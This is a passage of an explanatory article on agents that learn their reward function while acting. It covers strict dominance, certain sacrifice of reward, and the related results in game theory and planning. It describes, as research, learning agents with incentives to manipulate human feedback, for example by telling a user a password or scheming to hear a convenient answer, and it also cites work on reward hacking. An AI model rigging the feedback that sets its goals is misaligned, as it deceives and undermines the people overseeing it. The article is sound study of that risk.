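# Policies that do worse under every reward function: strict dominance and guaranteed sacrifice of reward in learning agents

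## What does it mean for an agent to learn its reward function while it acts?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (usually a computer program) tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function determines how much it collects by assigning a number to what the agent did and what happened in response. A designer normally writes this function in advance, but some agents have to learn it from people's answers, choices or demonstrations. Some of these agents learn it in the same run in which they collect the reward, and they can end up choosing a way of behaving that scores lower than an available alternative under every reward function they might learn.

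Reward functions are hard to write, so people turned to learning them. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, describe the usual process of writing one. The designer starts with a proxy, a simple function that seems roughly right. The agent then finds an easy way to score highly on the proxy through behaviour nobody wanted, so the designer adds a requirement, and the cycle repeats.

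### Two stages or one run

Most methods separate learning the reward function from acting on it. Inverse reinforcement learning, for example, infers the function from someone's observed behaviour. Other methods infer it from a person's stated preferences between two courses of behaviour. The agent then maximises the inferred function, which its actions do not change.

*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) points out that this separation has a drawback, because the questions come before anyone knows which answers the later decisions will depend on. An assistant that infers and acts at the same time can ask about what it needs to know at that moment. Armstrong and colleagues note that a person who stays involved throughout can also correct a faulty reward function when the agent discovers a way to exploit it.

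They call the single-run arrangement "one life" learning. They worry that if the agent maximises its reward function while a human's feedback is still determining what that function is, the agent's actions can change the feedback, and the agent may gain by changing it. They cite an algorithm whose nominal task is to ask a user for a secret password. The algorithm indirectly earns reward when the user enters the correct password, so it has an incentive to tell the user the password.

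*Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong's introduction to the 2020 paper, illustrates the difficulty with a coin that somebody flips and leaves on a rock. An agent may visit the coin for a few minutes in one hour's time, and has to estimate which side will be showing in two hours. It starts with a probability of one half for heads, then relies on whichever side it last saw. The same starting probability and updating rule apply if the agent can also pick up the coin and turn it over, so the rule doesn't distinguish between learning which side is up and choosing it. An agent that turns the coin to heads last sees heads, and correctly concludes that heads will be showing.

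Human answers can be like the second coin. In a reply to a reader of his post *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, Armstrong wrote that the AI's actions can influence what the human says, so the human's answer is not a variable that the AI discovers out in the world.

Researchers still study and propose arrangements like this. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) study assistance games, in which an assistant helps a user but cannot observe their shared goal. They propose these games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widespread method of training AI assistants. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) treats a version with many rounds, where the assistant sees only the human's action and must respond to it. The human's preferences are fixed before play begins, so the assistant cannot alter them. A proposal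 by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, quoted in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, is closer to the troublesome case. Users would report, for instance, how satisfied they are while the agent learns, and the reward function would adapt to these reports over time.

### The formal setting

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the agent takes an **action** from a finite set at each step and receives an **observation** from another finite set. A **history** is the sequence of actions and observations so far. Every run lasts n steps, and a history that reaches step n is a **complete history**.

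A **policy** is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives the probability of each possible next action, given the history so far. An **environment** gives the probability of each possible next observation, given that history and the action the agent has just taken. An observation can depend on the whole history, so the agent's first action can affect the last observation it receives.

The agent does not know which environment it is in. It has a **prior**, which assigns a probability to each environment on a list, and it updates those probabilities by Bayes's rule as observations come in. The model assumes the agent knows how the parts fit together and all the relevant probabilities, so it can calculate how likely each complete history is under any policy. For each environment, it multiplies the policy's probabilities for the actions by the environment's probabilities for the observations,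 then it averages the results across environments, weighted by the prior. The agent can therefore predict which observations it is likely to receive and what it will conclude from them.

A **reward function** assigns each complete history one number, the total reward for the run. Reinforcement learning more often gives reward at each step, but adding up those rewards yields a function of this type, and the paper's results also hold for step-by-step rewards. A reward function has a value even on complete histories that would leave the agent certain that some other function was the right one, and comparisons between policies will depend on those values.

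A **learning process** is a rule that assigns a probability distribution over reward functions to each complete history. For example, it might give probability 0.7 to one function and 0.3 to another after one history, but probability 1 to the second function after a different history. The definition does not require the history to be evidence of anything.

Armstrong defended this broad definition in an earlier post, *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning*, which came out of work with Jan Leike and Laurent Orseau. Every learning method, whether it uses a cooperative algorithm, questions and answers, or observation of human behaviour, leaves the agent at the end of the run with an estimate of how probable each reward function is. The map from histories to those estimates therefore captures everything about the method that matters for the agent's final reward. Partway through a run,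 the agent can also hold a running estimate, which is a forecast of the final distribution.

This definition is broad enough that "learning" covers some strange cases, such as an agent that writes down its own reward function and then reads it back. Armstrong admits in a footnote to *Learning and manipulating learning* that it might make more sense to reserve the word for the better-behaved processes. He keeps the broad usage because people generally call "ask your programmer" learning, even though such a process can be manipulated.

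A **candidate reward function** is one to which the learning process gives positive probability on at least one complete history. Armstrong and colleagues call the set of candidates the image of the learning process. The set depends only on the learning process, so it can include a function even if the agent knows that none of the histories leading to that function can happen. They note that their main results still hold if one counts only the histories that are possible given the prior.

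### A child asks a parent

The running example has a single step. A child who is hesitating between two careers asks one parent which to pursue. The actions are asking the mother (M) and asking the father (F), and the observations are the answers "banker" (B) and "doctor" (D). The child adopts the answer completely, so after "banker" the reward function is R_B with probability 1, and after "doctor" it is R_D with probability 1.

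By assumption, banking yields reward more easily than medicine. The example represents this with simple constants, setting R_B to 10 and R_D to 1 on every history. These two constants stand in for the career, which is not modeled. Each complete history consists of one action and one observation, and there are four such histories.

| History | What happens | Score under R_B | Score under R_D | Function the child adopts | Score that counts |
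|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MB | The mother answers "banker" | 10 | 1 | R_B | 10 |
| MD | The mother answers "doctor" | 10 | 1 | R_D | 1 |
| FB | The father answers "banker" | 10 | 1 | R_B | 10 |
| FD | The father answers "doctor" | 10 | 1 | R_D | 1 |

There are also four possible environments, one for each pair of answers the parents would give if asked. In μ_BB both would answer "banker". In μ_BD the mother would answer "banker" and the father "doctor", in μ_DB it is the other way round, and in μ_DD both would answer "doctor". The child hears only one answer. If the mother says "banker", this rules out μ_DB and μ_DD, and a child who initially thought all four environments equally likely now assigns probability one half to each of μ_BB and μ_BD. The child then knows its reward function for certain, but doesn't know what its father would have answered.

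### What the agent maximises

The agent looks for the policy with the highest value, where the value of a policy is an average over the complete histories it might produce. Each history counts in proportion to its probability. What the average is taken over is the score which that history receives from the reward function learnt on that same history; if the learning process leaves several functions in play, their scores are weighted by their probabilities. In symbols, with π for the policy, ξ for the prior, ρ for the learning process and h for a complete history:

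V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) × [ Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) × R(h) ]

If a child assigns equal probability to the four environments, asking the mother leads to MB half the time and MD half the time, so its value is ½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5. Asking the father has the same value. If the child is instead certain that it lives in μ_BD, it asks the mother, because that leads to MB, which has value 10, while asking the father leads to FD, which has value 1.

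The complete history h appears twice inside the brackets, as the thing being scored in R(h) and as what selects the scoring function in P(R | h, ρ). An action can therefore raise the value of a policy by leading to a history that scores better, or by leading to one on which a function that gives higher scores applies, and the formula adds both effects into a single total. In μ_BD, the nine-point difference comes entirely from the second effect. Asking the mother and asking the father both score 10 under R_B and both score 1 under R_D, so the child would have no reason to choose one parent over the other if either function were held fixed.

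*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) considers an agent that judges all its options by its initial beliefs, instead of letting the history select the reward function. The agent gives probability one half to each of two reward functions (Armstrong calls them utility functions), one of which counts cakes and the other deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it may first ask which function is correct, expecting either answer with equal probability. It will then act on the answer it receives.

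Suppose the agent scores every outcome with its present half-and-half mixture. If it asks, it will produce one cake or three deaths with equal chance, which is worth ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 1.5 = 1 under the mixture. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which is worth 1.5, so it chooses not to ask. An agent that judges its later, better-informed choices by its earlier, less informed beliefs has a standing motive to avoid learning. With the formula above, the cake counts fully in the case where cake is correct and the deaths count fully in the other, so asking is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2, against 1.5 for not asking, and the agent asks. The second appearance of the history gives a learning agent a reason to learn, so it cannot simply be removed from the formula.

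The sum in the brackets assigns one number to each complete history, so it can also be read as a single fixed reward function. For the child, the last column of the table lists these numbers. An agent that learns its reward function in this way therefore makes the same choices as an ordinary agent that maximises that fixed function and learns nothing about its goals.

### Origin of the problem

The value formula predates the result about policies that do worse under every reward function. *Value learners & wireheading* attributes much the same rule to a 2011 paper by Dewey. Under that rule, the agent weighs each possible future history by the chance of bringing it about and by the utility functions that would hold if it happened. In 2015, Armstrong used a version with "worlds" in place of histories, and wrote that an agent that foresaw a convenient answer would scheme to hear it and give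 up some utility to do so.

The stronger claim, that an agent can lose reward under every candidate function at once, dates from Armstrong's 2018 post *Why we want unbiased learning processes*. He illustrated it with an agent that has two actions and two reward functions, and left the proof that well-behaved learning processes rule out such choices to a forthcoming paper. He published that paper, *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, with three DeepMind researchers, Jan Leike, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg, in the 2020 proceedings of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). The paper uses "riggable" for the learning processes that the post calls "biased", those which the agent can push in a chosen direction on average. It contrasts them with "uninfluenceable" processes, which depend only on facts about the environment. It also uses "sacrificing reward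 with certainty" for what the post calls following a strictly dominated policy.

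## Can one policy be worse than another under every reward function?

No policy does worse than another under every possible reward function. Armstrong's claim about lost reward covers only the candidate reward functions of one learning process, and one policy can do worse than another under all of those. Whether this happens depends on which functions are candidates and on which other policies the agent could have followed, including policies that choose at random.

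### All conceivable reward functions

Leave aside for now what the agent learns, and score a policy A by one fixed reward function R. Its average score is

J(A, R) = Σ_h P(h | A, ξ) × R(h)

where the sum runs over the complete histories and ξ is the prior, as before. Suppose A averages 2 under R and another policy B averages 5. Now reverse the sign of R on every history. The result, −R, is also a reward function, and under it A averages −2 and B averages −5, so A is ahead. This works for any two policies, so a policy that loses to another under one function beats it under a different one. It works for single histories too. If every history that A can produce scores below every history that B can produce, the reversed function puts all of A's histories on top.

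A constant reward function gives every history the same number, so all policies tie under it. The child's two reward functions are constant, so the two choices of parent tie under both.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, prove the stronger result that every policy is optimal under some reward function. They work with Markov decision processes, a standard model in which the environment is in one of several states, and the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. For any given policy, their proof uses a reward function that gives 0 for each action the policy might take in the current state and −1 for any other action. The policy then always totals 0, which is the highest total any policy can get.

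The same construction works for complete histories if a history's reward is minus the number of its actions that the policy would never have taken. For a child who always asks the mother, this function is 0 on MB and MD and −1 on FB and FD, so asking the mother is the only optimal policy. A child who tosses a coin to choose a parent might take either action, so the function is 0 everywhere and every policy is optimal. A policy that picks at random between two others has an average score between theirs, so it can tie with the better one but never beat it.

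Most of the paper is about pairs of reward functions that rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues show that if agents may follow any policy, including random ones, two reward functions avoid such a conflict only when they rank all policies identically or when one of them makes all policies tie. Most pairs of reward functions therefore conflict. Dominance is still possible, because two functions that disagree about many pairs of policies can agree that one particular policy is worse than another.

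### Where a restricted set comes from

The same paper's example of a household robot shows how a restriction produces this kind of agreement. The robot chooses which rooms to clean out of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, so it has eight deterministic policies (policies that involve no chance). Cleaning each room earns a reward of zero or more, and the rewards add up. Cleaning only the attic and the bedroom therefore never earns more than cleaning all three rooms. If every room's reward must be greater than zero, cleaning all three earns strictly more than each of the other seven policies under every allowed reward function.

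This conclusion depends on the restriction on reward functions being correct. If someone is asleep in the kitchen and cleaning it might be worth −1, the set has to include functions that give a negative reward for cleaning the kitchen, and under some of those the robot does better by not cleaning it.

In *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, Regan and Boutilier (2010) mention that such sets of reward functions can come from observations of a user's behaviour, an incomplete set of answers about the user's preferences, or information from experts. Each source typically places linear constraints on the rewards, and the set contains every function that satisfies them. Suppose the cleaning robot has time for only one room, and any non-negative rewards are possible. Then no choice of room is worse than another under every function. If the user says that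 a clean kitchen is worth more than a clean attic, cleaning only the attic becomes worse than cleaning only the kitchen under every remaining function. Further answers can only remove functions from the set, so more policies may become dominated, but those already dominated will stay so.

A set of reward functions can also be a short list. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) starts from a finite number of decision processes that may differ in their reward functions and in how the environment responds to actions.

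For an agent that learns its reward function while acting, the learning process determines the set, which consists of the candidate reward functions. A designer may add a candidate by allowing one more possible answer to a question, without thinking of this as restricting anything. If the candidates include a constant function, or both a function and its negative, no policy can be strictly worse than another under all of them.

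### Losing to a mixture

Comparing policies two at a time can miss a case of dominance, even with a short list of reward functions. For example, suppose a robot has one hour to work and two reward functions. R₁ counts the windows it cleans, and R₂ counts the floors it washes. The robot can clean three windows, wash three floors, or do one of each, since changing tools takes up much of the hour.

| Policy | Average score under R₁ | Average score under R₂ |
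|---|---|---|
| Windows only | 3 | 0 |
| Floors only | 0 | 3 |
| One of each | 1 | 1 |
| Fair coin: windows only or floors only | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Doing one of each beats "floors only" under R₁ and "windows only" under R₂, so neither of them beats it under both functions. The policy in the last row does. It tosses a fair coin at the start and then spends the whole hour on one job, which averages ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5 under each function. It therefore dominates "one of each" in expectation, meaning that its average is higher under every function in the set. Under each function, however, half of its runs score 0. A biased coin also averages above 1 under both functions if the chance of windows is between one third and two thirds.

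The mixture counts as a policy here because a policy may choose at random and may depend on the whole history so far. Skalse and colleagues illustrate why memory matters with an agent in a hallway. Mixing "always go left" with "always go right" means picking a direction once and sticking to it. An agent that sees only its current position and chooses a direction afresh at each step would wander back and forth.

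The weakness of "one of each" also shows when someone is unsure which reward function is right and gives weight w to R₁ and 1 − w to R₂. "Windows only" is then worth 3w, "floors only" is worth 3(1 − w), and "one of each" is worth 1 whatever the weight. The better of the first two policies is always worth at least 1.5, so no weighting makes "one of each" optimal.

If a quicker tool change lets the robot do two of each in the hour, the policy that does both scores (2, 2) and is no longer dominated. At equal weights it is worth 2, while the other two policies are worth 1.5 each, and it is optimal for every w from one third to two thirds. No mixture of the other two dominates it, because any such mixture's scores under R₁ and R₂ add up to 3, and beating 2 under both functions would take a sum above 4.

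### The general condition

These two tests are equivalent for any finite set of reward functions R₁, …, R_k. Some policy, possibly a random mixture, has a higher average score than A under all k functions exactly when no weighting makes A optimal. A **weighting** is a list of nonnegative numbers w₁, …, w_k that add up to 1. It gives the combined reward function w₁R₁ + … + w_kR_k, and A is optimal for the weighting if no policy has a higher average score under that function.

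If B beats A under every R_i, then B also beats A under every weighted average of the R_i, so A is not optimal under any weighting.

The other direction uses the minimax theorem. Imagine a game in which one player chooses a policy B and an opponent chooses one of the functions. The first player receives B's lead over A, which is J(B, R_i) − J(A, R_i), and the opponent pays it. Both players may randomise, and the opponent's probabilities are a weighting w. Average scores are linear in the probabilities of the histories: a policy that follows B with chance p and C otherwise scores p times B's average plus 1 − p times C's. With finitely many actions, observations and steps, there are also only finitely many deterministic policies to mix. Under these conditions the theorem guarantees that the first player can secure the same amount whether he commits himself first or second:

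max_B min_i [J(B, R_i) − J(A, R_i)] = min_w max_B Σ_i w_i [J(B, R_i) − J(A, R_i)]

Suppose that no weighting makes A optimal. Then for each w, some policy does better than A, so the best lead over A on the right-hand side is positive. This best lead changes continuously with w, and the possible weightings form a closed and bounded set, so it has a smallest value, ε, which is also positive. The left-hand side equals ε too, so a single policy B leads A by at least ε under every function on the list. For the robot that does one of each, the opponent's best weighting is half and half, the best policy is the fair coin, and ε is 0.5.

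Game theorists know this equivalence from a different problem, in which a player has to choose a strategy without knowing what the others will do. The opponents' possible strategies take the place of the reward functions, and the player's belief about them takes the place of the weighting. In *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, Pearce (1984) proved that a strategy is not a best response to any belief exactly when some strategy, possibly mixed, strictly dominates it. With several opponents, the belief may have to treat their choices as correlated, according to lecture slides from Columbia University. This complication doesn't arise here because the reward function is the only unknown.

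Statisticians had a related result decades earlier. *Justifiability and Dominance* (Battigalli, 2026) traces it to Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s connecting statistical inference with game theory, and calls the equivalence the Wald-Pearce Lemma. Wald and Pearce both used the minimax theorem. In Wald's setting, the unknown is the state of the world, and a decision rule has a score in each possible state. Statisticians call a rule *admissible* if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one.

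Admissibility is a stricter condition than not being strictly dominated. Suppose the robot could wash one floor after cleaning three windows, for a score of (3, 1). "Windows only", at (3, 0), would still be optimal when all the weight is on R₁, and no policy would beat it under both functions. But it would be inadmissible, because the new policy ties it under R₁ and beats it under R₂. Excluding such cases in the finite setting requires a policy to be optimal for some weighting in which every weight is positive.

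### Non-dominated policies in planning

Regan and Boutilier call a policy *nondominated* if it is optimal for at least one function in the set of possible reward functions. Their set is a bounded region with flat sides rather than a short list, and it contains every weighted average of its members. Adding all the weighted averages to a finite list of functions produces a region of this kind. This doesn't change which policies are strictly dominated, since a policy that does better than another under each function on the list also does better under the averages. By the condition just proved, a policy that is optimal nowhere in the region therefore does worse than some single policy, perhaps a random one, everywhere in the region.

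The paper includes a drawing of the simplest case, in which one number determines the reward function. Each policy's score, plotted against that number, is a straight line, and a policy is nondominated if its line is the highest somewhere. Four of the five policies in the drawing meet this condition. The fifth is always below one of the others, but which one depends on the number.

Nondominated policies matter for minimax regret, a rule for choosing a policy when the reward function is uncertain. A policy's regret under a reward function is how much less reward it earns than the best policy for that function. The rule picks the policy whose largest regret across the set of possible reward functions is smallest. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) attributes the rule to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it. Regret is always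 measured against a policy that is optimal for some reward function, so an algorithm only has to search the nondominated policies for that comparison policy. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, note that the recommended policy can itself be a mixture of nondominated policies, because any dominated policy in the mixture can be replaced with a better one.

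Random policies can lower the largest regret, as the robot with one hour shows. "Windows only" and "floors only" each have a largest regret of 3, "one of each" has 2, and the fair coin has 1.5. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) states that planners generally need random policies to hedge against several possibilities. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, however, allows only deterministic policies that depend on the current state alone. If the robot had only its three deterministic policies, "one of each" would minimize the largest regret, although no weighting of R₁ and R₂ makes it optimal. Without the coin, no available policy is better than "one of each" under both functions. A claim that a policy is dominated therefore needs to specify the permitted alternatives as well as the set of reward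 functions.

To find the nondominated policies, Regan and Boutilier start with a policy that is optimal for an arbitrary reward function in the set. Their algorithm changes the action in one state and searches for a reward function under which the changed policy beats every policy found so far. If it finds one, it adds the optimal policy for that function to the collection. It stops when no such change beats the collection under any reward function in the set. They tested the algorithm on randomly generated problems with 64 states, varying the number of dimensions in which the reward function could differ. Each row of the table gives averages over 20 problems.

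| Dimensions of the reward function | Average number of nondominated policies |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.05 |
| 4 | 10.2 |
| 6 | 759.6 |
| 8 | 6,116 |

The counts vary widely between problems of the same kind, but the growth is far larger than that variation. Adding states had little effect by comparison. With two reward dimensions, going from 4 states to 64 raised the average count from about 3.5 to about 11. The more freely the reward function can vary, the more policies are optimal for at least one reward function. Skalse and colleagues proved that when it can vary without restriction, every policy is optimal for at least one. In a later paper, *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier report that the full collection is generally too large to be much help, so they add and remove policies while questioning the user.

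Definitions of "nondominated" differ over ties. Oh and Kim require a policy to be strictly better than all the others under some reward function, which lets them divide the set of reward functions into regions, each with one policy. The fair coin doesn't meet this requirement, since at equal weights it only ties with "windows only" and "floors only", but it is nondominated under Regan and Boutilier's definition.

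### Worse under most functions

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) also requires a policy to be strictly best under some reward function, but it allows any rewards that depend only on states, not on actions. Some policies still fail this test. Suppose an agent starts in state X, can stay there or move to Y, and can stay in Y or move back, with each step's reward counting half as much as the one before. If X gives a reward of 1 and Y gives 0, staying in X is worth 2, moving to Y for good is worth 1, and going back and forth is worth 4/3. If Y gives 1 and X gives 0, the values are 0, 1 and 2/3. Going back and forth is never the single best choice under any such rewards, so the paper classifies it as dominated.

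However, no alternative beats this policy under every reward function. Whatever rewards are assigned to X and Y, it scores exactly the same as a policy that stays in X with probability one third and otherwise moves to Y for good.

The paper's main results are about what is optimal for *most* reward functions. As a simple illustration, suppose an agent can go left, to a single final state, or right, where it can choose between two final states. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be arranged on the three final states in six ways. The 3 is on the right in four of these, so going right is better under most arrangements, but going left is better in the other two. Turner and colleagues define "most" by this kind of count over the ways of rearranging rewards among states. They acknowledge that the count weights all arrangements equally, although designers may be more likely to specify some than others.

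*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a claim of a similar form. It gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe when it pursues virtually any fixed objective that scores only outcomes. Safe objectives still exist under those conditions, but a designer would have to supply a prohibitive amount of information to specify one.

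The count behind "most" depends on including every rearrangement of the rewards. For each reward function with the largest reward on the left, swapping two rewards gives a function with the largest reward on the right. A learning process need not include both functions. Suppose it has only two candidates. Both assign a reward of 1 on the left, and they assign 2 and 3 to the two final states on the right in opposite orders. Under both candidates, going left scores 1 and going to either final state on the right scores at least 2.

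## Must the loss be certain, or is a lower average enough?

With those two candidates, an agent that goes left scores less on every run than an agent that goes right. The robot that does one of each job loses to the fair coin only on average. Armstrong and colleagues based their definition on losses that occur on every run. A lower average under every candidate reward function is too weak a test, because even an agent that learns the right function and acts on it can have one.

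### A loss on every run

Take two policies, π and π′, and a history h_m from which both continue. This can be the empty history at the start of the run. The policy π′ **sacrifices reward with certainty** to π on h_m if

R(h) > R(h′)

for every candidate reward function R, every complete history h that π might produce from h_m, and every complete history h′ that π′ might produce from h_m. In other words, the worst outcome of π scores above the best outcome of π′ under each candidate. The scores of different functions need not be comparable, so π could lead by 1,000 to 999 under one function and by 2 to 1 under another.

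In one variant of the child's problem, Armstrong and colleagues subtract a point under both reward functions for asking the mother. Asking her now scores 9 under R_B and 0 under R_D, whatever she answers, while asking the father still scores 10 and 1. Asking the mother therefore sacrifices reward with certainty relative to asking the father.

Now suppose that on one visit in a thousand the mother also gives the child a present worth two points. The averages for asking her barely change, to 9.002 and 0.002. But a visit with a present scores 11 under R_B, which is more than 10, so the definition no longer applies. It fails if even one pair of histories overlaps under one reward function, however improbable the pair. It also fails if there is a tie, because the inequality is strict.

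Chance in the agent's own behaviour has the same effect. A child who asks the mother 99 times in 100, and otherwise the father, does not sacrifice reward with certainty to a child who always asks the father. The first child could happen to ask the father every time, which can produce the same history and therefore the same reward. Many learning algorithms keep a small probability of trying every action, and an agent that does this throughout the run never sacrifices reward with certainty, even if it gets less reward on nearly every run.

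Allowing random policies as alternatives makes no difference here, though it mattered a lot for comparisons of averages. If every possible run of a random policy beats every run of π′, then so does every run of each deterministic policy it might turn out to follow.

The starting history matters more. Armstrong's 2018 post compared whole runs from the beginning, whereas the 2020 definition can start the comparison at any point, so it covers more cases. Suppose a coin toss gives the child either 0 or 50 points before it asks anyone. From the start, asking the mother might end at 59 under R_B and asking the father at 10, so the ranges overlap. Once the coin has landed, asking the mother gives 59 instead of 60, or 9 instead of 10, so the child is sure to lose a point by asking her.

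Game theorists have a similar test. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, cites work by Friedman in which one strategy "overwhelms" another if its worst possible outcome is strictly better than the other's best. Li considers the resulting solution concept too strong for his purposes, because repeatedly eliminating overwhelmed strategies solves almost none of the games in mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs auctions and similar procedures. His own standard, obvious dominance, allows ties and compares outcomes from the point where the two strategies first diverge.

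In one of Li's auctions, an inferior choice can be hard to spot because its possible outcomes overlap with those of a better one. Bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Someone who values the object at $10 never gains by bidding $11 instead of $10. The extra dollar makes a difference only if the highest rival bid is between the two, and then the bidder pays more than the object is worth. Yet a bid of $11 might win at $6, a gain of $4, and a bid of $10 might win nothing. To see that $11 is the worse bid, the bidder has to compare both bids against the same rival bid. If the highest rival bid is $6, for example, both win at $6.

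The definition of sacrificing reward with certainty requires no such matching of cases. Anyone who knows which histories each policy can produce, and how the candidate reward functions score them, can tell when a policy meets it without knowing any probabilities. The drawback of this simplicity is that the definition misses many policies that are plainly worse.

### A lower average under every function

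Requiring only **dominance in expectation**, meaning a higher average under every candidate reward function, covers more of these cases. It covers the child whose mother occasionally gives presents, since 9.002 is less than 10 and 0.002 is less than 1.

It also catches policies that nobody should want to rule out. In a note at the end of *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, Armstrong considers an agent with two reward functions, each equally likely to be correct. The agent can do nothing, which leaves both at 0, or it can check which function is correct and maximise it, which raises the correct function to 1 and lowers the other to −2.

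A robot from another of his posts, *reward function learning the learning process*, fits this description. Its owner wants it either to cook or to wash, and it can go to the owner's room and ask which. The function R_C rewards cooking and R_W rewards washing, and I assume that asking is free. Armstrong's numbers would fit a case where cooking makes a mess and washing soaks the ingredients. The robot that asks and then obeys scores as follows.

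| What the owner wants | Probability | Score under R_C | Score under R_W | Score under the correct function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | ½ | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Washing | ½ | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | −½ | −½ | 1 |

Doing nothing averages 0 under both R_C and R_W, so it dominates asking in expectation. But the robot that asks gives its owner what they want on every run, while the robot that does nothing never does. Armstrong concludes that asking is clearly the right choice here, despite its lower averages.

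The owner's wish is settled before the robot asks, and asking only reveals it, so the robot isn't manipulating anything. The result also doesn't depend on an unusually harmful side effect. With ten equally likely functions, suppose maximising the correct one raises it by 1 and lowers each of the others by only 0.2. Each function then averages 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.08, again below 0. With more possibilities, each function is more often one of the wrong ones, so it takes less harm to pull every average below zero.

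An agent that refused all such policies would often have no use for what it learned. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by contrast, the agent learns its true reward function after some time and maximises it from then on.

The weightings from the previous section don't justify the robot's policy either, because it is worth −½ under every fixed weighting of R_C and R_W, while doing nothing is worth 0. An agent that kept judging by its initial half-and-half mixture would do nothing, for the same reason that the agent with the cakes and the deaths chose not to ask.

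### Where the two averages part

The plain average under R_C covers all the worlds the robot might be in, including those where the owner wants washing. It splits into two parts:

−½ = ½ × 1 + ½ × (−2)

The first part comes from the worlds where R_C is correct and the second from the worlds where it is not. The robot's losses under R_C all fall in the second part, where the owner doesn't want cooking and the score under R_C measures nothing anyone cares about. Likewise, its losses under R_W all fall in the worlds where R_W is incorrect. The value formula from the first section counts only the gains, which are ½ × 1 from the worlds where R_C is correct and ½ × 1 from those where R_W is, for a total of 1.

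*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) compares policies one environment at a time, using a single reward function and a set of possible rules for how the environment responds to actions. One policy dominates another if its average is at least as high under every one of those rules. By that standard, neither of the robot's policies dominates the other under R_C, because asking scores 1 higher in one environment and 2 lower in the other. The standard does not account for which reward function is correct in each environment.

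### Scoring each function only where it is correct

The missing connection is a probability P(R | μ), which states how likely R is to be the correct function in environment μ, whatever the agent does. For the robot it is 1 or 0, depending on what the owner wants. Together with the prior ξ it gives P(R), the overall probability that R is correct, and by Bayes's rule it also gives P(μ | R, ξ), the probability of each environment on the assumption that R is correct. The **conditional score** of a policy under R uses these last probabilities:

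J*(π, R) = Σ_μ P(μ | R, ξ) × Σ_h P(h | π, μ) × R(h)

A policy π′ is worse than π in this conditional sense if J*(π′, R) is less than J*(π, R) for every reward function R that has some chance of being correct. The robot that asks has a conditional score of 1 under both functions, and the idle robot has 0. Doing nothing is therefore worse than asking under both functions by this standard, although asking was worse under both by the plain averages.

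The conditional scores are also what the agent's value consists of, provided that it learns about R only by learning which environment it is in. Its probability for R after a history h is then the average of P(R | μ) over the environments, weighted by its updated beliefs. Putting this into the value formula and collecting the terms for each function gives

V(π) = Σ_R P(R) × J*(π, R)

Assistance games have the same structure. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a single draw at the start fixes both the state of the world and the human's reward function. The players maximise the average return over these joint draws, so each reward function contributes to the average only in draws where it is the true one.

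*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes a bet about cake that shows how far the two kinds of average can diverge. Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If their robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 from sharing. Someone who thought the colours equally likely would expect only 15 for each, and would say that sharing dominates the bet.

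Critch and Russell average each person's utility using that person's own beliefs, just as the conditional score uses a separate set of probabilities for each reward function. They prove that if a policy cannot be improved for one person without a loss to the other, it is optimal in a combined problem that begins with a weighted coin toss to decide whose beliefs and utility function apply. For a learning agent, the coin decides which reward function is correct. Unlike Alice and Bob, who hold rival opinions about one cake, the agent has two sets of probabilities that are consistent parts of a single prior.

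### Why a certain loss passes both tests

A policy that sacrifices reward with certainty is also worse in the conditional sense. For each candidate R, choose a number g(R) between the best score that π′ can reach and the worst that π can. With the penalty for asking the mother, 9.5 works for R_B and 0.5 for R_D. Every run of π′ scores below g(R), so its average is below g(R) in every environment that has positive probability, and so is any weighted average over those environments. By the same argument, the average for π stays above g(R). The weights P(μ | R, ξ) give J*(π′, R) < J*(π, R), and the prior's own weights give plain dominance in expectation. If the comparison starts from a later history, the agent's updated beliefs replace the prior.

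The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose the parents always agree, so the correct function is the one they both name. With the occasional present, asking the mother has conditional scores of 9.002 and 0.002, against 10 and 1 for asking the father. Asking her is a mistake under either function, even though she doesn't lead to a loss on every run. A lower average counts as a mistake only if it leaves out the worlds where the function is wrong.

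### When no function is the correct one

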